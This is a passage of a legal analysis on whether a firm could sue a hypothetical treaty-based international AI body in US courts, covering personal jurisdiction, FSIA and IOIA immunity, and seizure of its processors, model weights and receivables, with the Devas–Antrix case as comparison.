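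It is less certain that the rule in *CC/Devas* covers international organizations. The rule comes from a section of the FSIA that gives courts power over a "foreign state". Dismissed employees of the Washington-based Organization of American States raised the issue soon after the FSIA took effect. In January 1978 the trial judge held that the section covered organizations too, because the IOIA gives them the immunity of governments. Two months later he withdrew that order and dismissed the case, as the appeal ruling, *Broadbent v. Organization of American States*, recounts. His new opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Broadbent v. Organization of Am. States* (1978), noted that the section names only foreign states and that the FSIA "makes no mention of international organizations". The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal without settling the question.

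The judge's last remark was wrong, because an FSIA provision on seizing property expressly covers organizations designated under the IOIA. But that provision may strengthen his conclusion, because it shows that Congress could name organizations when it wanted to, and Congress did not name them in the section on jurisdiction. The judge in the Cuban doctors' case also separated immunity from the rest of the FSIA, holding that a plaintiff need not deliver court papers to an organization by the methods the FSIA sets for states. By the same reasoning, an organization might share a state's immunity without being subject to the FSIA's rule on personal jurisdiction.

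If that rule does not apply, at least some claims must meet the older minimum contacts test. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Does Not Require Minimum Contacts in Award Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that this test still governs where federal law borrows a state's rules on jurisdiction. The firm could probably meet it in Texas on the contract claim, since the body used processors there for months, and perhaps on the trade secrets claim. A decision in Geneva to refuse a licence would be much harder to connect to Texas.

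Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) describes *Fuld* as a ruling on cases where a federal statute authorizes jurisdiction. No statute clearly does so for international organizations, but Congress could pass one that names the AI body, as it did with the Palestinian organizations, and treats sales to Americans as consent to jurisdiction.

The firm could also argue that a body made up entirely of states is not a "person" with a constitutional right to due process. If the court agreed, it would not need to go further into the constitutional question. Some appeals courts hold that foreign states are not "persons" with this right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act’s Requirements for Personal Jurisdiction over Foreign States*. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they are, and the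 Ninth Circuit avoided the question in Antrix's case.

### A treaty that grants absolute immunity

In the last version, the founding treaty gives the body immunity from every form of legal process, and Congress has passed a law implementing the treaty. It no longer matters where the body is located or whether its activity is commercial. All three claims fail unless the body waives its immunity.

If the body had to arbitrate disputes with its suppliers, as CERN does, arbitrators could hear the $0.4 billion claim but not the exclusion claim. They might also be able to hear the trade secrets claim if the arbitration clause was broad enough. If the firm won, it might still have to rely on the body to pay voluntarily, because absolute immunity could block an American court from confirming the award.

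The likely results in an American court are as follows, assuming that the firm can establish personal jurisdiction:

| The AI body's position | Unpaid computing ($0.4 billion) | Trade secrets ($2 billion) | Exclusion ($20 billion) | Amount that survives immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the United States | Survives | Probably survives | Probably fails | $2.4 billion |
| Based in Geneva | Survives if payment was due in the United States | Uncertain | Almost certainly fails | $0.4 billion, perhaps $2.4 billion |
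| Protected by absolute immunity | Fails without a waiver | Fails without a waiver | Fails without a waiver | Nothing |

These are only the amounts a court could consider. The firm would still have to prove that the body owed the money, stole the secrets and caused the losses.

### What the firm could seize

Suppose the firm wins $2.4 billion from the body in Virginia, which refuses to pay. The rules on seizing property differ for states and their agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, a creditor can usually take a state's property only if it has a commercial use in the United States and a link to the claim, for example because the state used it for the commercial activity that the claim is about. If an agency does business in the United States, a creditor who has won under the commercial activity exception can take any of its property there,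 even if the property is unrelated to the claim.

It is unclear which rules would apply to an AI body. The IOIA compares organizations to "foreign governments", which suggests the stricter rules for states. The firm could reply that the body is a separate legal entity that several states own together. In *Mangattu v. M/V Ibn Hayyan* (1994), the Fifth Circuit treated a shipping company as an agency although six Gulf states owned it jointly. But a treaty organization with its own powers is not much like a shipping company, so the firm should plan for the stricter rules.

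Under those rules, the smaller debt might be harder to collect. The body uses the data centre in Virginia to run the model that contains the stolen methods, which ties the data centre to the $2 billion claim but not to the processors that the body rented in Texas. An arbitration award would solve this problem for the $0.4 billion, because a creditor with a confirmed award can take any property that the state uses commercially in the United States, unless the arbitration agreement rules that out.

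The processors are valuable and easy to sell. The body might object that the IOIA protects its property from "confiscation", with no exception for commerce. The better reading is that this ban stops governments from taking an organization's property for themselves, and does not stop creditors from collecting what a court has awarded them. A separate sentence in the U.S. Code covers court proceedings against an organization's property and gives that property the same protection as a government's. That sentence would have little purpose if every seizure to pay a debt were a confiscation.

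The IOIA also protects the property from search, so officials might be unable to enter the data centre to find the processors. If the body rented the processors from a cloud company, or the US government owned them, they would not be the body's property. If the data centre were used for both sales and safety research, the two sides would dispute whether its use was commercial. The FSIA also protects military property, including property controlled by a defence agency and used for a military activity, which could matter if the project worked on defence.

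A court could also treat the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, as property. They might be worth more than the hardware. The body would argue that the weights, as computer files it keeps secret, belong to its archives, which the IOIA makes inviolable. The firm could answer that archives are records of an organization's work, while the weights are a product, like a satellite or a machine. The IOIA does not define "archives", and no court seems to have decided whether they include model weights.

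Even if the firm won that argument, a judge would be very reluctant to auction the weights of a frontier model. The buyer could copy them or remove their safeguards, and the US government would almost certainly object. Selling the processors would be less risky. The firm could buy them itself, but it could only use them for small models or rent them out.

The firm could also try to collect the money that American customers owe the body. In *Connecticut Bank of Commerce v. Republic of Congo* (2002), creditors sought the royalties and taxes that oil companies owed Congo. The Fifth Circuit held that their claim depended on how Congo used that property, not how Congo had earned it. The firm therefore couldn't take income from selling models just because the sales were commercial. It would need evidence that the body spent the income on commercial activity in the United States. The FSIA also prevents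 creditors from blocking a designated organization's payments to foreign states, so the firm couldn't seize profits being paid to the body's foreign members.

Timing favours the body, because a creditor can freeze a state's property before judgment to secure payment only if the state has explicitly given up this protection. The body could ship processors abroad during the years of litigation, and it could move the weights much faster. A firm that rents computing time to an AI body should therefore ask for payment in advance, or for a waiver that covers seizure before and after judgment. A waiver of immunity from suit might not be enough. Under the UN's 1946 convention, for example, a waiver never extends to seizing property.

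If the body was in Geneva, the firm could probably collect only from the body's bank accounts, unpaid customer bills and equipment in the United States. As the Ninth Circuit explained, American courts can reach a foreign state's property only if it is in the United States, so they have no power over processors in Switzerland. The American assets might cover the $0.4 billion but probably not another $2 billion.

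Devas has still not collected from Antrix, eleven years after the arbitrators' decision. The award has grown to $1.3 billion with interest, according to Freshfields. The Indian courts have set it aside, finding that it resulted from fraud, and the court in Seattle must now decide whether Devas can still enforce it.
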